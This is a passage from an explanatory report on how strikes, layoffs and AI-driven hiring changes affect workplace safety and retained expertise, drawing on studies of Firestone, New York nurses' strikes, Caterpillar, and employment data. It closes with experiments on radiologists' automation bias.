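A good safety record soon after a mass dismissal means little unless one knows how the workload changed. The FAA could order airlines to fly less while it trained new staff, but a social media company cannot easily reduce the number of videos its users post. The FAA could also call on thousands of supervisors and managers who had been controllers, whereas a company that replaces a small specialist team with software may have no comparable staff to call on.

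The problem of counting errors also applies to AI systems. They can record everything they do, much as the FAA's computers stored radar tracks, but someone has to check the records. The NTSB found no facility that searched its stored data for unreported errors. Staff consulted the data only after someone had reported an error, to confirm it for disciplinary purposes.

The FAA needed custom equipment and expected to wait about a decade for it. An employer today can rent AI much sooner, so it could remove experienced staff and change the technology at the same time, which the FAA never did. The failure of the Advanced Automation System is also poor evidence that current AI cannot do skilled work. The system failed mainly because of how the FAA managed a large software project, before anyone could test whether controllers who only supervised it would notice its mistakes.

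## Strikes and layoffs as natural experiments: what happens to safety when experienced workers go

After the air traffic control strike, traffic, staffing and error reporting all changed at once, so it is hard to tell what the loss of experienced staff did to safety. Other strikes and layoffs make better natural experiments. Researchers did not arrange these events but can use them to compare affected and unaffected groups. For example, one factory may have a bitter dispute while another makes the same product without one.

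Safety can get worse in at least four ways when an employer loses or dismisses workers. The people who leave may take tacit safety knowledge with them. The workers who remain may have too much to do, take less care because they resent how the employer has treated them, or keep quiet about hazards because they fear for their own jobs. These problems call for different remedies. A careful handover might preserve some knowledge, but it would do little about resentment.

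### Defective tires from Decatur

In August 2000 the tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tires. The tread could suddenly come off the steel belts beneath it, making the tire burst. US regulators linked the Firestone tires under investigation to 271 deaths. In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas (2002) examined whether a labor dispute at Bridgestone/Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, had contributed to the defects.

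The dispute began in January 1994, when the company demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, 30% lower pay for new hires, and other concessions. The contract expired on April 1, and union members worked without one until July 12, when 4,200 of them went on strike at Decatur and four other sites. Firestone kept production going with managers and with replacement workers paid 30% less than the union rate. By May 1995, when the union gave up the strike, Decatur employed 1,048 replacements and 371 permanent workers. The company kept the replacements and took strikers back only as it needed them. The two sides did not ratify a new contract until December 1996.

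Almost all tires of the main recalled size came from Decatur and two other plants. The plant in Wilson, North Carolina, had no union, and the plant in Joliette, Quebec, had a six-month strike but no replacement workers, which Quebec law forbids. Krueger and Mas compared the three plants using damage or injury claims involving 2,597 tires made between 1991 and 1999. Four years after production, tires made in Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as tires from the other plants.

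Krueger and Mas used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change at Decatur with the change at the other plants over the same period. This allows for the possibility that Decatur always made worse tires, or that tires everywhere were worse in those years. They also adjusted for the number, age and type of tires. By this estimate, the dispute raised claims to about 4.4 times their expected level. Using a separate set of complaints to regulators, they attributed 35 of 67 fatal accidents, and about 46 deaths, to the excess defects.

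Firestone blamed the tire failures on the design of the Ford Explorer and the low tire pressure that Ford recommended. Neither could affect the company's own laboratory tests, in which a machine ran each tire at rising speeds until it burst, with the same load, pressure and temperature every time. Tires made in Decatur during the dispute failed about 17 miles sooner than expected from the results for other plants and for Decatur's later tires. They still met the standard for their speed rating, so a pass-or-fail check would not have revealed the difference.

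### When the defects peaked

The complaints, sorted by the month in which the plant made each tire, do not fit well with the obvious explanation, which is that the replacement workers were inexperienced. A retired Decatur worker did say that it took two years to become a good tire builder.

| When Decatur made the tires | Who made them | Complaints relative to production |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1994 | The regular workforce, facing demands for concessions | High |
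| July 1994 to early 1995 | Managers, replacements and union members who crossed the picket line | Relatively low |
| Late 1995 to mid-1996 | Replacements and returning strikers, side by side | Highest |

Lost skill cannot explain the first peak, because the experienced workers were still there. The 12-hour shifts cannot explain it either, because the company did not introduce them until the strike. The more likely explanation is that conflict made people less careful, or less willing to cooperate with supervisors and inspectors.

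The second peak has more possible causes. Relations were bad enough that the union fined members $4,500 if they had crossed the picket line and wanted to rejoin. According to a union document, supervisors put returning strikers on the hardest jobs and worst machines instead of the jobs they had held for up to 30 years. If so, the plant lost the use of some of their experience even after they returned.

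The low rate in between does not prove that the replacements built good tires, because inspectors may have been catching many of the bad ones. Decatur's manager testified that scrap levels were higher than expected during the dispute. Krueger and Mas suggest that the plant may have become less vigilant in the second half of 1995. They had to estimate monthly production from annual figures. The former president of the union local disputed the timing, saying most strikers did not return until December 1996, but a company executive testified that returned strikers made up over half of Decatur's workforce by 1996.

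This is still a study of one plant, and economists looked at it because its tires had failed. A dispute that did not affect quality would have produced no recall and no public data. Something else might also have changed at Decatur in 1994 and changed back after 1996, though Krueger and Mas say that would be "a remarkable coincidence". Their evidence that the dispute made the tires more dangerous is strong, but it is little help in estimating how often disputes do this.

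### Nurses' strikes in New York

Hospital strikes avoid this selection problem because researchers can study all of them, not just those that ended badly. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2010) covers 50 nurses' strikes at 43 New York hospitals between 1983 and 2004, half of which lasted 19 days or less. It compares patients admitted during a strike with patients at the same hospital in the rest of the year, and with those at other hospitals in the region.

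Normally, 1.86% of patients died in the hospital within ten days of admission. Among patients admitted during a strike, the rate was 0.36 percentage points (about 19%) higher, or 138 additional deaths among 38,228 patients. Readmissions within 30 days rose by 6.5%, though this figure comes from only 14 strikes. In the published version (2012), the increases are 18.3% for deaths and 5.7% for readmissions.

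Hospitals admitted fewer patients during strikes, but those patients were similar to the usual ones in age, income and severity of illness, and emergency and non-emergency admissions fell by about the same proportion. This suggests that the sickest patients did not make up a larger share of admissions than usual. Death rates did not rise in the weeks before a strike, so deteriorating hospitals probably did not provoke the strikes. Patients also stayed about as long and had about as many procedures as usual. Gruber and Kleiner conclude that the quality of care fell rather than the amount.

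The effect was clearest among patients whose conditions required the most nursing, as one would expect if the absence of the regular nurses was the cause. Hiring replacements didn't seem to help:

| | Strikes with reported replacements | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | 13 | 37 |
| Change in admissions | No noticeable fall | Down more than 55% |
| Usual death rate | 1.8% | 1.9% |
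| Increase in death rate, in percentage points | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The replacements let hospitals treat their usual number of patients, but those patients were still more likely to die. The strikers' resentment is a poor explanation, because they were outside the building. The temporary nurses may not have known the wards, the equipment or whom to call. After a 1999 strike at one Long Island hospital, its spokeswoman conceded that replacements were not the same as "people who have worked here for five or ten years". But the hospitals may also have hired too few replacements or less skilled ones, and Gruber and Kleiner had no data on either.

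The increase in deaths during nurses' strikes largely disappeared within about five days of a strike's end, but at Firestone the worst period came after strikers began returning. The nurses typically returned to the same jobs under a settlement, while the tire builders returned without a contract and worked beside their replacements.

Losing staff does not always harm patients. Gruber and Kleiner cite research by Salazar and colleagues on a strike by trainee doctors in a Spanish emergency room, where senior staff physicians took over. The physicians ordered fewer tests and patients left sooner, with no significant change in deaths or readmissions. The study covered only one hospital, so it could have missed a small increase in deaths. But the result is what one would expect if experience matters, because the replacements knew the hospital and had more training than the strikers.

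### Caterpillar's machines

Workers can also withhold what they know while they are still on the job. The construction equipment maker Caterpillar had no contract with its main US union from 1991 to 1998. Between two long strikes, the regular workforce was at work for more than two years. During that time, the union ran a "work-to-rule" campaign, in which members followed orders exactly and took no initiative.

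Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, used auction prices to test whether the machines got worse. He compared American and foreign machines of the same model, year of manufacture and year of sale, using data on about 48,000 used machines. Buyers paid about 5% less for American machines made during the dispute than they otherwise would have, or roughly $4,000 less for a typical machine. Independent appraisers also rated those machines lower.

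The discount lasted through nearly the whole dispute, so replacement workers cannot be the only cause. The finding depends on comparing closely matched machines. A simpler comparison showed no discount, which Mas attributes to production cuts that made American machines scarcer and propped up their prices. Lower resale prices also don't show that the machines were dangerous, since they could reflect early rust as easily as a badly tightened bolt.

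Mas estimated that the loss of quality cost at least $400 million, and that Caterpillar probably saved more than this by refusing the union's terms. His calculation leaves out customers who switched to other brands. If the calculation is roughly right, an employer can gain financially from a dispute that makes its products worse, especially when customers bear some of the cost.

### Layoffs without a strike

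Workers who remain after a layoff have no picket line to resent and don't work alongside replacements. If lost knowledge or overload has much effect on safety, injuries should still rise.

Layoffs did not clearly change the number of reported injuries at a US aluminum manufacturer. *Layoffs and the mental health and safety of remaining workers* (Elser, Ben-Michael et al., 2019) studied 30 of its plants from 2003 to 2013. Eight had cut their hourly workforce by at least 20% within three months. The study compared the workers who stayed with the same people a year earlier, and with workers at plants that had made no such cuts. Normally, there were about 38 injuries per 1,000 workers in a quarter. During layoffs, about 6 fewer workers per 1,000 reported an injury, with a margin of error from 13 fewer to 1 more.

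This finding is evidence against a large, immediate rise in injuries, but not strong evidence that layoffs are harmless. Most of the cuts came in 2009, in the depths of a recession, when the plants may have had less work, and the analysis did not adjust for output or hours. It also covered only the quarter of the layoff, and losing someone who understood a rare fault might not affect safety for years.

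Other records from the same workers are harder to reconcile with a safer workplace. During layoffs, about 16 more workers per 1,000 filled an opioid prescription and 10 more per 1,000 had an outpatient mental health visit. Elser and colleagues suggest that some workers may have hidden their injuries from the company and treated the pain with medication. Workers might also have filled prescriptions while they still had health insurance, or taken the drugs for distress, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

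The psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues surveyed 237 workers at two poultry-processing plants in 1999, according to ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001). One plant had laid off an entire shift. The other was replacing its swing shift with a night shift, and workers who couldn't switch expected to lose their jobs. Workers who feared a layoff said they paid less attention to safety and had more accidents and injuries.

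*Downsizing and layoffs affect health, safety of those who stay* (2007), an article for health professionals, adds that management expected both plants to produce as much as before. Probst thought that workers under this pressure might cut corners on safety to keep up their output, which would be a form of overload made worse by fear. But the survey compared anxious workers with calmer ones, and an accident can make someone worry about being laid off next. People who are unhappy at work may also give more negative answers to every question.

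*The differential impact of organizational restructuring and downsizing* (Mathisen, Tjora and colleagues, 2023) draws on surveys that Norwegian offshore petroleum workers completed every two years from 2007 to 2019. The surveys measured safety climate, which is how workers perceive their employer's attention to safety. It improved significantly between 2009 and 2019, a period that included large job cuts. In most of the surveys, however, workers who had been through downsizing or restructuring rated it lower than those who had not. Safety climate can therefore improve across an industry despite job cuts, perhaps because better equipment and rules outweigh their effects, while the workers closest to the cuts benefit less. The ratings are opinions and can't show whether those workers had more accidents.

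### When workers stop reporting

Layoffs can also make it harder for workers to raise safety problems with people who can act on them. Injury counts may then fall because workers report fewer of their injuries. Error counts may have fallen for a similar reason after the air traffic control strike.

Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011), in *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, looked for this effect in Austrian records of about 205,000 male factory workers from 2000 to 2006. They first checked whether workers had reason not to report accidents. In an average month, employers dismissed 0.75% of these workers. Workers who had reported an accident in the previous year faced a risk 0.15 percentage points higher, an increase of about a fifth. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between workers and between firms, so the higher risk does not merely reflect careless workers being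 fired.

The researchers then separated accidents that workers could hide from those they could not. They called an accident moderate if it led only to time off work, and severe if it led to a hospital stay, a disability pension or death. When a firm was dismissing more people than usual, its workers reported fewer moderate accidents but not fewer severe ones. If the work had become safer, both should have fallen. An earlier comparison of OECD countries by Boone and van Ours similarly found that non-fatal accident rates fell as unemployment rose, but fatal accident rates did not.

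The measured effect is small. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's dismissal rate, about 2 percentage points, reduced reports of moderate accidents by 2.1%. If the effect stayed proportional, a firm that dismissed 20% of its staff in a month would see about 22% fewer reports, but probably few firms in the data made cuts that deep. The data included only about 4,000 severe accidents, compared with 60,000 moderate ones, so a 2% drop in severe accidents would have been hard to detect.

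Underreporting can make a workplace look safer as it gets more dangerous. Suppose a factory has 100 minor accidents a year and workers report 80 of them. After a layoff, overload raises the number of accidents to 120, but workers are now afraid and report only 60% of them, or 72. The official count has fallen by 10% while accidents have risen by 20%. A manager could sincerely present the official figures as proof that the layoff did no harm.

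The missing reports can cause more accidents. In the model that Boone and colleagues use, an employer learns that a job needs better protection only when someone reports an accident. A nurse who hurts her back lifting a patient might get a lifting device or a colleague's help if she reports the injury. When layoffs are likely, she may decide that reporting is too risky, and the hazard remains. The model also implies that workers with secure jobs can report too much, leading employers to pay for precautions that are not worth the cost.

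Workers sometimes report more safety problems during a labor dispute. Complaints from Caterpillar's workers to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, more than tripled in 1992 and nearly doubled again in 1993, while complaints at its competitor Deere barely changed. The share that led to official violations stayed about the same, which Mas takes as a sign that the workers were not inventing problems. These workers had a union and an outside agency to complain to. The comparison with Austria suggests that silence depends on how exposed workers feel, and that a dispute can increase reporting if they have some protection. But a complaint to a government agency may also mean that workers have given up on telling their managers.

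### Which mechanism each study can identify

| Study | Mechanism it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firestone | Resentment, from the peak before the strike | How much of the later peak came from lost skill, misplaced workers or poor inspection |
| Nurses' strikes | None on its own, though lost knowledge fits the strikes with replacements | Whether the replacements were too few or less skilled |
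| Caterpillar | Resentment, while the regular workforce was on the job | Whether the machines were dangerous |
| Aluminum plants | None | Whether workers had fewer injuries or hid them |
| Poultry plants | None, because fear and overload came together | Whether insecurity caused accidents or followed them |
| Norwegian oil | None | Whether lower ratings reflected real hazards |
| Austrian factories | Silence | How strong the effect is in a mass layoff |

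The evidence that an operation becomes less safe when experienced workers leave is therefore less direct than the evidence that it becomes less safe when workers are mistreated or frightened. One reason is that none of these researchers measured what the departing workers knew. A better test would compare two groups of replacements with the same training, numbers and workload, only one of which had worked at the site before.

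### Replacing people with people

In none of these studies did AI replace the workers. The Firestone and hospital replacements were people, who could learn the job and notice things nobody had told them to look for. Software might miss an unfamiliar hazard that a temporary nurse would catch, or it might catch faults that tired staff overlook. The 18% rise in deaths during nurses' strikes therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if a hospital replaced nurses with software.

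Fully automating a task would remove resentment and silence from the task itself, because software has no job to lose and no grievance over pay. Both problems would remain among the people who train the system, check its output or deal with the cases it cannot handle. The evidence from Decatur and Austria applies most directly to those people if they have just watched their colleagues lose their jobs.

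Replacement by AI may also last longer than a strike. The nurses came back within weeks, and most of the tire builders came back eventually. An employer that replaces its staff with AI may not want them back, and after a few years may not be able to find them. Evidence from strikes could therefore understate the long-term loss of knowledge. It could also overstate the immediate harm, because an employer that plans to automate can test the system while its experienced workers are still there, which a hospital facing a walkout in ten days cannot do.

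## Employment data: whose jobs AI is displacing, and what experience is lost

An employer that dismisses its experienced workers after a dispute loses their knowledge all at once. US employment data suggest that AI usually displaces people by reducing the hiring of beginners, while experienced staff keep their jobs. Employers then lose knowledge slowly, as older workers retire and nobody has trained to succeed them.

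### Young workers in exposed jobs

Some of the most detailed figures come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible the work was to automation by language models.

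Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups therefore fell by 19% relative to the less exposed groups, compared with 15% by July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so there was no general loss of jobs.

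The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much as the rate in the least exposed jobs.

Employment also varied with how people used AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over whole tasks or work through them with the model. In occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower. There was no clear difference for workers over 40. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 was about 2% higher.

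Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Neither figure is clearly better. If AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is more accurate.

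Occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. But by November 2022 they had already returned to their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they kept falling for more than three years afterward.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13 points in ADP's records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that recent changes to the survey's weights explain part of it. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms. The 19% figure is therefore good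 evidence about those firms but probably too high for the country.

### Firms that adopted AI

If AI is behind the decline, it should be larger at firms that use AI. Two studies tested this and disagree.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 until early 2023, when it began to fall at adopters. After six quarters it was down about 9% relative to other firms, while the trend in senior employment hadn't changed. The decline came from reduced hiring, as juniors at adopters were less likely to leave than before.

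For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff and accountants. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had the same earnings and hours as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

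The two studies define adoption differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. The Danish study counted workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, while the American study counted firms that were recruiting someone to build AI into their work. Such recruiting is a much stronger sign that a firm planned to change the size of its workforce. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the near-zero result is weak evidence about 2026.

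Neither design handles expectations well, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI may still stop hiring juniors if it expects to need fewer of them. In Denmark, this would lower hiring at both kinds of workplace and hide the effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that expectations also matter in the United States, because junior hiring fell sooner after ChatGPT's release than one would expect if firms had automated the work first. If those firms overestimated AI, the decline could be temporary.

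According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Iscenko and Millet found that postings for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT. Equal cuts in postings can still produce very unequal changes in employment, because a general hiring freeze hurts people without a job more than people who already have one. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that AI mainly hurts juniors.

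### The missing office jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published in November 2026 by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, estimates that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. That was 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for a little under half of the shortfall, and the rest is growth that did not happen. Other employment rose by 4.4 million over the same period. Irwin and Brown write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

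The estimate assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its earlier pace, although the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) listed both automation and the correction of overhiring as reasons for the job losses in finance, information and business services.

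In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries where AI use is widespread was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. If the average were 20 in every 100 postings, for example, this would be a drop to about 18 or 19. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

### How a team loses its experience

A hiring freeze and a mass dismissal can eliminate the same number of jobs but have very different effects on a team's experience. In an invented example, a team's ten members have 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 years of experience, an average of 9. Every two years the longest-serving member reaches 20 years and retires, and a beginner takes their place.

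Suppose that AI can do half the work of the ten-person team. One employer stops replacing the people who retire. Another dismisses all ten workers after a dispute and hires five beginners to supervise the system, and all five stay.

| | Right after the change | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hiring, no AI | 10 people, average 9 years | 10 people, average 9 years | 10 people, average 9 years |
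| Hiring freeze | 10 people, average 9 years | 9 people, average 10 years | 5 people, average 14 years |
| Dismissal | 5 people, average 0 years | 5 people, average 2 years | 5 people, average 10 years |

The team's average experience rises every year under the hiring freeze, which would hide the problem from a manager who judged the team by that number. After ten years nobody on the team has less than ten years' experience, and after twenty years nobody is left. The employer still has plenty of time to end the freeze, since a beginner hired in year 10 could work beside an experienced colleague for another decade.

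The dismissed team's replacements have no experienced colleague to learn from. After ten years, their average experience is slightly higher than the normal team's, but they had to discover everything they know about the operation for themselves or read it in a manual. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs every eight years and last occurred a year before the change. When it recurs in year 7, six of the seven people left under the hiring freeze have seen it before, but none of the five replacements has.

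Years of service are only a rough measure of tacit safety knowledge. Some people learn little in a decade, and a new system can make old knowledge useless. The example also assumes that AI takes over work as fast as people retire. If AI takes over more slowly, the shrinking team will have plenty of experience but too little time to use it.

The sudden loss of experience through layoffs is also easier to contest than the gradual loss through a hiring freeze. A dismissed team can go to court, to a union or to a newspaper. When an employer quietly stops hiring, the people who would have got the jobs don't know they lost out, and existing staff may prefer the freeze to layoffs. A union that negotiates protection for its current members could therefore prevent the sudden loss but not the gradual one.

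### Who will replace the senior staff

Beginners traditionally learn a job by doing its simpler tasks, such as fixing small software bugs or reviewing routine documents. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2023, junior job advertisements from firms that had adopted AI were less likely to include tasks that AI can do. Harder work could still have taught juniors the trade, but they found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior jobs.

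Employers also seem to expect more of the beginners they do hire. The consulting firm PwC analyzed more than 1 billion job postings and found that entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI were seven times more likely to require skills once associated with senior staff (reported in Fortune, 2026). Applicants can't meet a requirement for judgment unless someone has given them a chance to develop it.

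*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) treats this as a problem in the supply of experts. A technology that does beginners' work and makes experts more productive is a clear benefit as long as the number of experts stays the same. If it also keeps beginners away from the best mentors and firms, there will be fewer experts later. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because the workers it trains can leave for a competitor.

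The damage might be smaller than this suggests. Anecdotal reports cited in the same paper describe graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and they may learn the trade there. That would only partly replace the lost safety experience, because much tacit safety knowledge is specific to one site. AI may also help beginners. Several experiments cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger found that it raised the productivity of less experienced workers most, although workers can produce more with AI without learning to recognize when it is wrong.

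AI has also created some oversight work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. These included reviewing AI output for quality and compliance. This work could become the new apprenticeship if junior staff do it alongside someone experienced, but not if only senior staff do it, because they would be using their knowledge without passing it on.

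Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the idea that employers still value what AI can't easily copy. But their index of tacit knowledge is built from measures such as required work experience and on-the-job training, not knowledge of hazards. The occupations most affected so far are also mostly office jobs, so the data are a better guide to who will check software or customer service in ten years than to who will monitor an ammonia plant.

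Successors to today's senior staff will matter less if AI becomes reliable in rare and dangerous cases before those staff retire. That is possible, given how fast AI is improving. An employer that stops training people is betting that it will happen, and if it doesn't, the employer could need a decade to develop experienced replacements.

### When employers blame AI for layoffs

Some employers dismiss experienced staff and say AI is the reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026, and Salesforce, a business software company that replaced 4,000 customer support workers with AI agents. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs there unnecessary.

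Counts of layoffs attributed to AI rely entirely on the reasons employers chose to give, and they are easy to misread because AI's share depends on which layoffs are included. According to press figures that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas repeat, employers laid off more than 100,000 tech workers in 2025 and named AI as a primary driver in over half of the cases. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies announced job cuts, counted about 55,000 cuts attributed to AI in the United States that year, out of about 1.2 million in all industries. Both sources put the number of AI layoffs above 50,000, but this is more than half of the tech layoffs in the first count and less than 5% of the cuts across all industries in the second.

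Employers have good reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because investors would rather hear that a company is ahead in technology than that it hired too many people in 2021. Mills Rodrigo (2026) writes in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that employers have already begun to use AI to justify cutting labor costs, whether or not it can replace the workers. But blaming AI can anger customers and the remaining staff, so some employers probably don't disclose that AI replaced jobs. Counts based on employers' announcements could therefore be too high or too low.

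An employer may also cut jobs because it sincerely but wrongly expects AI to do the work next year. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, and in the next, 14% said that it had. The respondents may not have been the same people, so the difference isn't an exact measure of how many employers were wrong, but it suggests that many expected AI to reduce their headcount sooner than it did.

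Another possible cause of job losses is a change in US tax law. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they incurred it, which made programmers more expensive just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the gap for young workers persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The tax change could still explain layoffs at a particular company.

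The payroll data offer a rough check on what employers say. If AI were already causing many layoffs, separations should have risen in exposed occupations, but they fell among young workers in those occupations. However, a study by Hyman and others, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, finds suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so the pattern may differ by place or group.

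The usual response to AI so far has been to hire fewer beginners, which bears on whether disputes cause automation. AI alone doesn't explain very well why an employer would instead dismiss an entire experienced team, as the eating-disorder charity NEDA did and TikTok largely did in London. The reason need not be retaliation, since Block cited AI for deep cuts with no union involved. But these dismissals depart from the usual pattern, which is a reason to ask for evidence that the software was ready. None of these employment studies recorded whether a firm had a labor dispute, and a few hundred dismissals would not show up in data on millions of workers anyway.

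### Employers that changed their minds

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-center jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts, saying calls were increasing and the bank was offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologized, and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant before deciding it didn't need the jobs.

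The bank seems to have misjudged how much work there was, which is a simpler mistake than failing to understand what its workers knew. The people answering the phones could tell that the queue was growing, and the union gave them a way to make the bank listen. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of workers' ability to escalate problems than for the value of their tacit knowledge. The mistake was also easy to correct, since only a few weeks had passed. But the bank let the affected workers choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving, so withdrawing the cuts didn't guarantee that it would keep all their experience.

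In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting human agents again. Even if hiring restores the number of agents, the new recruits may lack the knowledge that earlier agents had.

Both mistakes came to light because customers noticed them quickly. A call center gets thousands of calls a week, and customers complain about bad answers and long waits. An employer that has lost the only person who could recognize a rare fault gets no such feedback until the fault occurs. Employers are therefore more likely to reverse these decisions when the lost expertise was used daily than when it was needed only in emergencies.

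As with reports of retaliation, the known cases are the ones that were publicized. A company that rehires under a new job title has no reason to tell anyone, and neither does one whose AI replacement works well. A survey of firms that rehired would help only if it separated those that took people back for the same tasks from those that were growing. It would also need to ask whether the same people returned, because an employer can fill every job it cut and still have nobody who remembers how the work was done.

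## Experiments and field studies: can the remaining people catch the system's errors?

Employers that automate a job usually keep some people to check the system's work. Researchers can test these reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they miss. Most of the good evidence comes from medicine, where the right answer is easier to establish than in content moderation or customer service.

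### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them, because engineers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

An operator who runs a plant by hand learns how it responds and stays in practice. Once a machine runs the plant, the operator practices only when the machine fails. Those failures tend to be hard cases, since the machine handles the easy ones. The operator therefore has to solve harder problems with less practice, often in a hurry. The rest of the time, the operator watches a display on which almost nothing changes, and people can't do that attentively for long.

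The problem may not show under an automated plant's first supervisors, because they learned the job by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

She was writing about plants whose controls could handle only what engineers had foreseen. Some current AI systems do well on unusual cases, so people may no longer be better than the machine at the cases it leaves to them.

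Researchers now tend to study two parts of her argument separately. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people stop practicing because a machine does the task. Dismissing experienced staff makes automation bias worse only if experience protects against it, whereas deskilling can also affect the experienced staff an employer keeps.

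### Does experience protect against automation bias?

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. For each image, the radiologists chose one of the standard categories that doctors use to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

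| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little reason to pay for experience. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones, but even the very experienced group chose the right category less than half the time.

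The experiment was artificial. No real AI system produced the suggestions, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, probably more than any hospital would tolerate. The percentages also don't show how each group would have done without suggestions.

Later studies have filled some of these gaps. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. There were probably only three readers in each group, and the AI's errors in these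 scans were all false alarms. Experience might protect less well when the AI misses a real aneurysm, because nothing on the screen would prompt a second look.

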